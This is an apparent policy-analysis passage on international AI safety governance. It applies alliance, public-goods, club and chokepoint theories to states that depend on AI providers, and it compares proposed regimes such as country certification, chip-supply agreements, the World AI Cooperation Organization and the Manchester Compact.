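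Olson and Zeckhauser themselves acknowledge that a country will pay for something that benefits it privately, even if its allies gain too, and Portugal is an example. Much protection against AI-assisted attacks also benefits whoever pays for it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a hospital has selfish reasons to fix. Free-riding should be worse where most of the benefit goes abroad, as when a customs service checks whether local firms are reselling chips to China.

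Olson and Zeckhauser think a large ally's threats to expel a small one have little force, because an ally that falls to the common enemy makes the enemy stronger. The small ally also knows that the large one values the alliance more and would lose more by withdrawing its own forces. In this theory, weakness is an advantage in bargaining, and small states have no need to leave an alliance that requires so little of them.

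The economist Charles Kindleberger reasoned similarly about the world economy. *Hegemonic stability theory* recounts his conclusion that only one dominant country, a "stabilizer", would have both the means and the motive to keep the system steady. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, replied that this theory has two versions. In one, a benevolent leader pays for the public good and lets other states free-ride, while in the other, a coercive leader makes the small states pay. The United States could act as a benevolent leader by testing models at its own expense and giving away the results, or as a coercive one by refusing to sell chips to any country that did not hire inspectors and pay for tracking equipment. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* treats both kinds of leadership as hierarchical rule, so either the leader or the small states may bear the cost of a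 hierarchical regime.

The coercive version is more plausible for AI than it was for NATO. The United States could not credibly threaten to leave Belgium undefended, but it can withhold chips from a country without directly making its own cities less safe. Snidal also rejected the assumption that states need a dominant leader to act together. His models showed that a leader's decline can produce a better and fairer result. This might happen in AI if the United States could no longer afford all the testing, and Japan, Britain and the European Union found that their own contributions now made a difference.

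### One careless state or a few capable ones

How much a free-rider matters depends on how contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the usual case, in which contributions add up, with two others. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contributor provides, just as a sea wall protects the people behind it only as well as its lowest stretch does. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If five states contribute 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10, and the smallest contributor stops, the amount of the good falls from 24 to 23 when contributions add up, stays at 10 under the best-shot rule, and falls from 1 to 0 under the weakest-link rule.

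Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security. In a simple version of the model, a state adds protection until the chance of a breach, multiplied by what it would lose, equals the cost of one more unit of effort. If that unit costs 1, a state that would lose 20 stops when the chance is 1 in 20, and a state that would lose 2 stops at 1 in 2. When security depends on the highest effort, the first state does all the work and both states face a risk of 1 in 20. When it depends on the lowest effort, the risk stays at 1 in 2, however much the first state would like to spend.

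The more worried state would then do better to help its neighbour. If it covers 80 per cent of the neighbour's costs, the neighbour keeps reducing the risk until it is 1 in 10. The worried state gains 8 from this and spends about 3.5, including its own extra effort. A provider that depends on data centres in poor countries being run carefully may therefore get more for its money by paying for guards and engineers than by paying for inspections.

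Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal when the smallest contribution sets the outcome (the weakest-link rule) than when contributions add up, and further short when only the largest counts (the best-shot rule). If each state maintains a stretch of a shared sea wall, a state that neglects its own stretch floods itself, so it has less reason to shirk. Its main worry may be that its neighbours will neglect theirs. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each party will do its part if it expects the others to. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that AI governance may be an assurance problem. Reliable information about what others are doing would then help more than punishment. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design self-enforcing institutions for goods close to the weakest-link type. But these results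 apply best to states with similar interests. In Varian's model, when costs differ, adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds protection very expensive.

The security of model weights fits the weakest-link rule well, since a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. If each site that stores a model has a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent with five sites and 33 per cent with twenty. A country that stores no copy does not add to this risk, however careless it is. Giving customers their own copies would add to it, because the model could then be stolen from any of them.

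Controls on misuse are also near the weakest-link end, because a criminal who wants help breaking into a computer network will look for the company or data centre that checks its customers least. Open-weight models make such places more useful. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps with some of their safeguards switched off. A small country that lets anonymous customers rent enough chips could therefore do real damage, although not as much as a careless frontier developer.

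Still, one lax country does not make the others' efforts worthless. Criminals lose time when they have to move, and a small data centre can serve only a limited number of them. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses such "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking chips, keeping dangerous weights from rogue actors and blocking harmful uses, so if one measure fails, another may still prevent a disaster. A regime against misuse could probably survive a few small defectors, but not dozens with large data centres.

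Control over highly capable systems depends mostly on the few companies that build them. Research into control methods is close to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control such systems and publishes it, the others can use it, so free-riding on the research by a state such as Kenya does little harm. Getting every developer to apply the method is harder. If any one of five developers could lose control of a system with worldwide effects, everyone depends on the most careless of the five. That developer is the weakest link, and because it is in a provider state, perfect compliance by 150 dependent states would not make up for its carelessness.

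Dependent states and leading states also have different incentives to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two rival blocs and concludes that its stability depends on how much defecting first would improve a bloc's chance of winning the AI race. Most dependent states have no chance of winning, so defecting would not bring them this benefit. Their free-riding on safety research does little harm, except that the leading states may do too little research if they consider only their own benefit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a jointly funded international project for AI safety research partly for this reason.

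### Clubs that keep something back

A regime can reduce free-riding by withholding a separate benefit from countries that don't contribute to the public good. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club of this kind in 2015. Members would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Suppose a country would have to spend $2 billion a year on cutting emissions, and would get nearly all the benefit of other countries' cuts anyway. It would do better to stay out, but a tariff that cost its exporters $3 billion a year would make joining cheaper. In Nordhaus's simulations, ambitious coalitions collapsed without penalties, while small trade penalties could sustain a large one.

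An AI club could withhold chips, models or market access from non-members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that use trade as a reward for joining, and compares them with the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems off the EU market. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests publishing safety findings for everyone but licensing other valuable inventions cheaply to members. This division is sensible because hiding a safety method from non-members would also put members in more danger.

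Expulsion has a similar drawback. An expelled country loses its supply of new chips but keeps the old ones, and it has less reason to watch who rents them. The threat of expulsion is therefore more useful before the chips arrive than after. Under the weakest-link rule, a club that expels its most careless member may make everyone less safe.

Nordhaus imagined one club, but AI has two possible leaders. *Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence* (2022) models an established superpower, a rising one and many small countries that depend on them. When dependence is low, neither superpower forms a club. When it is moderate, the established superpower forms one and deters its rival from forming another. When it is high, both have clubs of equal size. The model treats small countries as identical and is not about AI, but it suggests that greater dependence on AI may make a second club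 worthwhile instead of strengthening a single regime. A government that dislikes American safety rules could then join the Chinese club.

### Chokepoints and the way out

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a few states came to have so much to withhold. Businesses build networks for efficiency, and new users tend to join the hubs that already have the most users. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

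To watch or cut off the users of a network, a state also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States and its European allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. On the internet, American agencies collected enormous amounts of information through American companies, but the government had no legal power to order those companies to shut other countries out. It now has some legal power to do so in AI. Suppliers that host their AI models can also observe the customers who use them.

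Every use of this power gives other states a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman describe how China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States barred the Chinese firm ZTE from its supply chains, and how Russia took an interest in alternative payment systems after Western threats over SWIFT. States stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them than staying. Farrell and Newman, following the political scientist Daniel Drezner, think the system is most likely to break down through defection by American allies. Allies rely on the networks more heavily than China or Russia do, and they control important hubs or could build their own, as Europe did with the satellite navigation system Galileo.

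More recent writing is gloomier. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, describes how the United States must now defend itself against other powers' chokepoints. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) warns that everyone becomes less secure when everyone tries to use chokepoints.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) formalise the argument in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. The dominant state can demand a concession only if complying would hurt the target no more than losing access to the dominant state's network. Other countries foresee the demands and subsidise domestic substitutes, even inferior ones. Each ignores the fact that its withdrawal makes the shared system smaller and less useful to the others. In the simplest version, every country cuts itself off completely, and all are worse off than they would have been without the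 coercion. The dominant state can gain by limiting its own power to coerce, because more countries then stay in its network. Lake also expects successful leaders to restrain themselves, but for the sake of legitimacy. An American promise not to cut off customers arbitrarily would fit both theories, so it would not show which was right.

In this model, even a small alternative supplier can greatly weaken a dominant supplier's threats. Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between controlling 95 per cent of an input and controlling 85 per cent. If buyers can switch between suppliers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the market makes the input about 4.5 times as expensive. At 85 per cent the price rises 2.6-fold, and at 75 per cent it doubles. Buyers therefore benefit far more from the first ten-point fall in the dominant supplier's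 share than from the next. Huawei makes too few AI chips to give dependent states much protection today, but American threats would lose much of their force before its output came close to Nvidia's.

### A worked example

A short calculation brings these arguments together. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real country. A state complies with a safety rule if

c ≤ b + q(1 − r)L

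Here c is what the state gives up by complying, b is the safety the state itself gains by doing so, q is the chance that the provider catches a breach and cuts the state off, r is the chance that the state loses access even if it complies, and L is what it would lose by having to use the best substitute.

The formula comes from comparing two choices. A state that complies gains b, gives up c and loses access, worth L, with probability r, so its payoff is b − c − rL. A state that breaks the rule keeps c but loses access with probability r + (1 − r)q, because the provider may cut it off for no good reason (probability r) or, if it does not, may do so as punishment (probability q). Complying therefore reduces the risk of losing access by only q(1 − r).

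Let c be 2, b be 0.5 and q be 0.5.

| Situation | L | r | Right-hand side | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes, reliable provider | 6 | 0 | 3.5 | Complies |
| Good substitute, reliable provider | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | Defects |
| Poor substitutes, erratic provider | 6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | Defects |
| Fair substitute, somewhat erratic provider | 4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | Defects |

In the last case, either change alone would have left the state compliant. The right-hand side is 2.5 with L at 4 and r at 0, and 2.6 with L at 6 and r at 0.3. A provider that becomes slightly less reliable just as its competitors improve may lose customers it expected to keep.

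The two changes are also connected. A state that means to obey the rule has no use for a backup if r is 0. If r is 0.3, a backup that lowers L from 6 to 4 reduces the state's expected loss by 0.6, so it will give up as much as 0.6 to get one. But once it has the backup, it no longer has enough reason to obey. Hedging that begins as insurance against arbitrary treatment can therefore end in defection, which is a simplified version of Farrell and Newman's argument.

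These quantities are all hard to measure. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that a country's dependence on a supplier lies in how well it could replace that supplier, but researchers have usually measured how much it buys. A ministry that sends every request to an American model may have a low L if it could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro in a month. The American order of June 2026 gave governments a reason to raise their estimate of r, because it cut off customers who had broken no rule. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, notes that Washington lifted the order after nearly three weeks and argues that it was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. The availability of those models also kept L down.

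Raising q costs money. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that a pause in frontier AI development between two rivals can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the deal. More monitoring is needed over time because growing compute shortens the time a secret project would take to reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months, and cheaper monitoring extends that period. A provider checking data centres in a hundred countries has a different task, but it must also decide how much inspection is worth paying for.

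If b is larger than c, the threat is unnecessary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the leading powers may choose restraint for their own sake if they fear a catastrophe enough. A dependent state might likewise keep its own AI agents contained without pressure. For weakest-link goods, however, b depends on what other states do, because guarding a model's weights achieves little if another copy is left unprotected.

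### What the calculation leaves out

The formula has no term for legitimacy. If inspections stopped and q fell to 0, the state in the example would give up 2 to gain 0.5 by complying, so it should defect at once. If a government kept complying for years, that would be evidence of either a sense of obligation or some benefit that the formula omits. Researchers can deliberately vary such incentives in laboratory experiments on linked sanctions, which is nearly impossible with real states.

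It also treats compliance as all or nothing. Take the strongly dependent state with L at 6 and r at 0, whose payoff from real compliance is −1.5. Suppose it can pass a law and never enforce it, which takes 0.2 off its payoff and lowers the chance of detection to 0.2. Its payoff is then −1.4, slightly better than real compliance and much better than the −3 from open defiance. In this case, dependence leads the state to pass the law but not to enforce it. To change that, a provider would have to make its inspectors check whether the law is enforced.

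Besides lowering L, a rival provider can reward defection. China could pay for data centres, train officials or offer better terms to a government that leaves the American system. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China's free models follow the method Huawei used in telecommunications, giving something away and then selling the equipment and services around it. A country might therefore escape one provider's rules but become dependent on another. Countries also differ in bargaining power. Gretzinger's speculative essay *The Compute Bloc* suggests that the European Union could trade access to its large market for access to compute, while a small country has nothing similar to offer. The formula also assumes that the provider will carry out its threat, even though its companies would lose customers.

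*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a trade crisis in which the target's concession is half the difference between the political pressure on its leaders and the pressure on the coercer's. In a simplified case, supplies fall from 100 to 70, which puts a pressure of 30 on the target's government. The coercer's government faces a pressure of 10, so the concession is worth 10. If voters in the target country think it shameful to give in and will tolerate the loss of the first 20 units, the pressure on their government drops to 10, the same as the coercer's, and the target concedes nothing. A threat that is strong by this formula may therefore fail because it is public and insulting.

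The theories predict different things, and some do not cover legitimacy. The entries below apply them to dependent states in an AI regime.

| Theory | Legitimacy | Free-riding | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion (Hurd) | Low, and lower after each use of force | States do only what inspectors can see | When monitoring weakens or a good substitute appears |
| Relational authority (Lake) | High while the provider protects others and restrains itself | States give up some autonomy but spend less on their own protection | When the provider exploits them or stops protecting them |
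| Alliance burdens (Olson and Zeckhauser) | No prediction | Common, with the largest state paying more than its share | Rarely open, since small states can stay and contribute little |
| Coercive leadership (Snidal) | Doubtful if small states bear the cost | Limited, because the leader makes them pay | When the leader can no longer enforce payment |
| Weakest-link goods (Hirshleifer) | No prediction | Moderate among similar states, worse among unequal ones | One careless state can endanger all |
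| Best-shot goods (Hirshleifer) | No prediction | Nearly universal, at little cost if the leaders do enough | Harmless unless a leading contributor stops |
| Clubs (Nordhaus) | Not required | Low if exclusion costs more than the rules | When a rival club offers better terms |
| Chokepoints (Farrell and Newman) | Allies acquiesce until they see abuse | No direct prediction | After repeated coercion, with allies' exit doing the most damage |

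## How hierarchical the proposed AI safety regimes are

How easily a dependent state can free-ride or defect also depends on who runs the regime. One can judge how hierarchical a proposal is by who writes the standards, who inspects whom, who can punish, whether provider states must obey the same rules, and how a member can appeal or leave. No international body yet performs all these functions for AI, so most of the evidence comes from plans, several of which leave some of these points open.

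### Certificates for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn its certificate by putting the organization's minimum standards into law and showing that it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips and models to those countries.

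Trager and colleagues outline separate licences for large models, the firms that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Only the data-centre licence would matter for a country with no frontier developer and one data centre with 2,000 AI chips. Its government would have to make the data centre's operator account for its chips, protect any frontier models it stores, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models or put them to high-risk uses. International auditors would examine the country's laws and its regulator. If the country failed the audit, its software firms could lose their export markets and its data centre could lose its supply of advanced chips.

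The plan is fairly equal on paper, since the United States would have to pass the same audit, but inspection would differ in practice. Each government would inspect its own firms, mainly to keep foreign officials from learning frontier developers' secrets. A government too poor to run a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms instead. International staff would then inspect companies directly in Kenya, for example, but review only the regulator's work in the United States. This is hardly domination, since Kenya would have asked for the service and would save money by it, but the United States would disclose much less.

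Trager and colleagues want the board to include frontier states, other states and independent experts. They also suggest reserving places for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Those places would pass to other countries as capabilities spread. They observe that even a consensus rule tends to favour powerful states. A frontier state might also recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, because the explanation could spread dangerous knowledge. Other members would then have to trust that state or reject a standard they could not assess.

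Punishment is the most unequal part of the plan. In the stricter version, every certified country must write the trade bans into its own law. Enforcement then becomes the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it, which reverses the usual free-rider problem. But if the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to stop buying AI from the country with most of the world's compute, and few would do so. Trager and colleagues concede that a key state's exit could start a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement, whereas a small country that left would hurt mainly itself.

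A country that failed its audit would get expert help to correct the faults, but Trager and colleagues describe no panel it could appeal to. The country might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism. However, those rules also let governments take action they consider necessary for their essential security, and the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

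### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency to check individual companies and data centres, whereas Trager and colleagues would audit governments. The agency is one of four institutions that Belfield thinks governments could build in stages, using access to chips as the main incentive.

Belfield starts with domestic law. Developers would notify their government before very large training runs, secure their data centres and share the results of safety tests. This is a hierarchy of governments over firms, but one part of it also applies to foreigners, because American companies would tell the US government about large computing jobs that foreign customers ran on their machines. Those customers would learn nothing comparable about American developers. Much of the American law that Belfield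 built on came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules and check whether developers followed them. At first its staff would only compare companies' published policies with their commitments. Later they might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and the replies would show whether the chips were being used for an undeclared training run without revealing its content. Inspectors would visit data centres last, if at all. For comparison, the IAEA took thirteen years to reach its model agreement on inspections.

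Belfield would limit inspections to the largest data centres, most of which are American. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, the IAEA verifies the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. Belfield's AI agency would therefore put the heaviest duties on its strongest member, the United States. If the United States let inspectors in, the agency would be less hierarchical than the nuclear regime it is modelled on. He thinks the members would probably be the United States and its allies, without China, because of the rivalry between the two powers, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fear of espionage.

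The agency could not punish anyone by itself, so Belfield's third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would supply the penalty. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The agreement would need the active support of only five governments: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Every other country would have a reason to comply "whether they initially agreed with it or not", in Belfield's words. This is close to a definition of coercion, though Belfield would let a state buy chips again once it came back into compliance.

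Belfield himself lists hierarchy among the drawbacks. Critics of the NPT object that it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not, and he expects similar complaints about chips. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers that might resent the conditions.

One technical option would make the agreement much harsher, because it could disable chips already delivered. Belfield describes a processor built into the chip that would slow or stop it unless a digital permit was regularly renewed. He intends it for smuggled chips, but whoever issued the permits could also disable a lawful customer's chips. A related device would let a frontier training run begin only after several parties had approved it. Dependent states could veto American developers' training runs if they held some of the approval keys, but if Washington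 and its allies held them all, everyone else would become more dependent on them.

The last institution is a public-private partnership, led by the United States, that would build frontier models with allied governments and the leading Western companies. Belfield considers voting by consensus, by majority and by financial contribution, as in the World Bank. He expects none of these, because each could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object and, if ignored, withdraw. The United States would also host and guard the computers.

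Some partners could credibly threaten to withdraw. Belfield imagines a rival project with Dutch lithography machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. He calls it a second-best choice, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military protection for it. Countries outside the alliance would have even less leverage. In a later phase, chip makers might temporarily sell their best products only to the partnership. Belfield rates the partnership as more legitimate than a private or purely American project. That is plausible from the allies' point of view, but countries such as Kenya and Brazil would have no say in any of the three.

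### Designs with little power to command

The United Nations' arrangements are the most equal and the weakest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue open to all member states and a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report on evidence without prescribing policy. The panel follows an earlier one that Britain funded (commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Neither body can inspect a data centre or punish a government. A state can ignore both without losing anything, so its participation is little evidence of whether it would obey a burdensome rule.

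National testing institutes have more practical influence. Britain set up the first, and in 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that the American and British institutes promised each other joint tests and shared data, and that Britain then made similar agreements with Singapore and Canada. These arrangements between agencies are voluntary. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the British institute cannot impose its decisions on governments or companies.

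Yet a country without its own institute will probably borrow another country's tests, and with them that country's judgement about which dangers matter. The deep structures of inequality that Zarakol describes could grow this way without anyone giving orders. Britain is party to all three agreements, so its methods may spread furthest. The institutes also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives the American ones a natural advantage.

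Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The signatories, about 15 per cent of the UN's membership, included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. China had proposed the body a year earlier, but no country had announced before the signing that it would join (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

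The World AI Cooperation Organization will be based in Shanghai and independent of the UN. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, summarises the agreement as a commitment to "extensive consultation" and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The summary mentions no inspections, penalties or voting rules. For now the body looks more like a development club than a safety regime. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China can easily withhold these places.

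Part of its appeal is status. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the founding conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Membership is worth more if the other members can outvote China. Until they disagree with Beijing about an important issue, outsiders will find it hard to tell consultation from Chinese leadership.

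### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement that would put most of its duties on the countries with frontier developers. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027 and wants the members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails:

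- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The middle two fall almost entirely on developers, and the first falls largely on them. Only the last would require much of a country that merely hosts computers or uses models. If the United States and China signed and kept such an agreement, they would accept duties toward their customers. This kind of arrangement could make a provider's authority legitimate even though the provider is itself a source of the danger.

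The compact would achieve little without both the United States and China, however many other countries signed, because either could cause the accident alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs both countries to join. If only the United States joined, a Chinese laboratory could still release a dangerous open-weight model, and American developers would complain that they alone had to let outsiders examine their models. If only China joined, independent experts would have no right to examine the most capable models in the world.

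The United States is more openly reluctant. A White House official said it would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The British plan may avoid this objection because it relies on an existing agency, the AI Security Institute, which is the renamed testing institute. The institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

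Britain presents itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its case would be stronger if it had already imposed binding rules on developers based there, including Google DeepMind. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government instead wants the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic law.

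### From least to most hierarchical

The ranking below depends mostly on who can punish and whether the strongest states face the same penalty as other states. It leaves out Belfield's domestic regulation because that is not an international regime.

| Design, least hierarchical first | Who writes the rules | Who inspects whom | Who can punish | Are provider states bound? | Appeal and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
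| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody; all members may speak | Nobody | Nobody | There are no rules to bind them | Leaving costs nothing |
| Network of testing institutes | The institutes, by agreement | Institutes test models that developers show them | Nobody | Only as far as they choose | Leaving costs shared test results |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, from a British draft | Independent experts check developers | Nobody so far | Yes, more than other states | Undecided |
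| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its members, with China as founder and host | No inspections announced | No penalties announced | Unclear | Unclear |
| International AI Agency | Members, probably American allies | The agency checks the largest data centres | Nobody, unless chip exporters help | Yes, and inspected most | Leaving is cheap without a chip agreement |
| Certification of countries | A board, perhaps with seats for leading AI states | The organisation audits governments, which inspect firms | All certified states, by refusing trade | On paper | No appeal panel; leaving costs trade |
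| Secure Chips Agreement | The agency and the chip exporters | The agency checks data centres; exporters track chips | Five exporting states | On paper | Compliance restores supply; leaving costs new chips |
| US-led partnership | Washington, after consulting allies | American agencies guard the project | Washington, by withholding access | Only by its own choice | Allies may object or withdraw |

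China's organisation could move up or down several places in the ranking once its voting rules are tested. The order of the last two regimes is also debatable. The partnership comes last because a single government decides, but it would cover only perhaps a dozen members, all of whom would have joined knowingly. The chip agreement would divide power among five exporters and apply it to nearly everyone else, including many who never consented. If hierarchy strictly means accepted authority, the partnership is more hierarchical than the chip agreement, which is more coercive.

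### Whether equal rules restrain the strong

A sceptic can read the certification plan as American power presented as neutral. The same audit applies to everyone, but the leading states would supply most of the expertise, might hold reserved seats, and could survive a penalty that would ruin a small member. The sceptic could also point to a footnote in which Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient for buying sensitive technology. A country could pass every audit and still be refused chips for an unrelated reason, such as its trade with Iran.

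The usual reply is that common rules restrain powerful states even when they don't make all members equal. If the United States wants to punish a certified country, it must either persuade the organisation that the country broke a published standard or act alone, in view of everyone who relies on the certificate. Other members can compare the case with their own and withhold their support, as Cuba's neighbours eventually did in Lake's example.

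The compliance formula from the discussion of defection gives a rough idea of the effect. The strongly dependent state with an erratic provider gave up 2 by complying and got only 1.7 in return, because it had a 0.6 chance of losing access even if it behaved well. Suppose a certification procedure cuts that chance to 0.3 and changes nothing else, so the provider has as many chips as before and the state is just as dependent on it. The return rises to 2.6 and the state complies. With these numbers, any procedure that brings the chance below one half is enough to make the state comply.

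The reply is right about how such a procedure would work, but the footnote shows that the certification plan restricts only the buyer and does not yet include the most useful part, which is limits on the seller. A better plan would guarantee certified countries a minimum supply of chips, or at least a reason and a hearing before a refusal. Without that, the sceptic's argument is stronger, and dependent states would have good reason to treat the certificate as one more condition of sale.

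The need to act quickly is another argument against procedures that involve many states. Trager and colleagues consider a club of aligned countries, which could start sooner and share secrets more freely, but countries outside it would be less likely to see it as legitimate or to comply. In an emergency, governments would probably choose the club. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaty frameworks and red lines before a crisis, partly so that governments are not "locked out" of the order that follows it. A weak state has more influence over a text it helps draft before a crisis than over one that two leaders settle within days during it.

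### Two rival hierarchies

All these designs except China's assume one main regime, but the world may get two. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing split between the United States and China at that summer's summits. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites a Financial Times report. Neither this group nor China's organisation has a safety regime yet, because the group's pact covers supply security rather than accidents and China's organisation has announced no safety rules.

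Two such regimes would probably overlap, since a ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips. Its government might follow American rules on chip resale and Chinese standards for the model, and look for the laxer rule where the two conflicted. Such countries would have more real choice than under a single regime, which makes their consent more meaningful, but they would also have less reason to accept burdensome rules. If each leader needs members, it will hesitate to expel one for careless record-keeping. The more permissive group would also determine how safe both groups are from misuse.

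The two powers could avoid this by agreeing on a few common rules. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that catastrophic risk helped put AI at the top of the agenda for the Trump–Xi meeting of September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that their governments held talks that month even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. If each power refused to supply a country that the other had cut off for breaking a safety rule, that country could not turn to the rival instead. A state that would have defected because it had a good substitute would then comply.

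Other states might fear this outcome more than rivalry, because they would lose their main source of bargaining power. Two providers with no competitor could treat customers arbitrarily, and a state that expected this would have reason to defect again, probably in secret. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. The Netherlands and Japan, which control parts of the chip supply chain, could ask for a hearing before any joint cut-off in return for helping to enforce it. Most dependent states have no similar leverage and would need the middle powers to ask on their behalf.

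## Statistical studies of dependence and compliance

No AI regime of this kind is operating yet, so there are no data on how often dependent states comply with one. The nearest statistical evidence comes from studies of older kinds of dependence on the United States, through troops, trade, aid and banking. Most of these studies use data on country-years (one country in one year) to test whether a country's dependence was associated with its behavior.

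### Measuring hierarchy

No dataset records whether one government accepts another's right to command. Lake therefore infers acceptance from ties that a government could choose to loosen. His four indicators cover American relations with other countries from 1950 to 2000.

| Indicator | How Lake calculates it | Highest score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops (security) | American troops in the country divided by its population | Panama |
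| Independent alliances (security) | 1 divided by the number of allies the country does not share with the United States; 0 if it has no American alliance | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
| Exchange rate (economic) | Four steps, from a floating currency to use of the dollar or a currency board | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade (economic) | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the same shares for China, Russia, Britain and France; never below 0 | Canada |

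Lake adds the two security scores together and the two economic scores together, then rescales each sum so that the highest country in 1995 gets 1. That country is Panama for security and Canada for the economy. The alliance score counts only formal treaties, so Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel get 0 despite their close military ties to the United States.

Lake's trade score comes closest to measuring AI dependence. A country whose trade with the United States is worth 30 per cent of GDP, and whose trade with the other four powers is worth 20 per cent in total, gets 10 points before rescaling. An AI version could subtract a country's purchases of Chinese chips and models from its purchases of American ones. Like Lake's score, it would not measure how easily the country could replace its supplier.

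### Security hierarchy and defence spending

Lake found in 2007 that subordination is linked to lower defence spending as a share of GDP, but this holds only for security hierarchy. *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, repeats the analysis with a model better suited to the uneven distribution of defence budgets and reaches the same result. It also tests whether subordinates start fewer militarised disputes with other states. The percentages below are calculated from the chapter's coefficients and standard errors.

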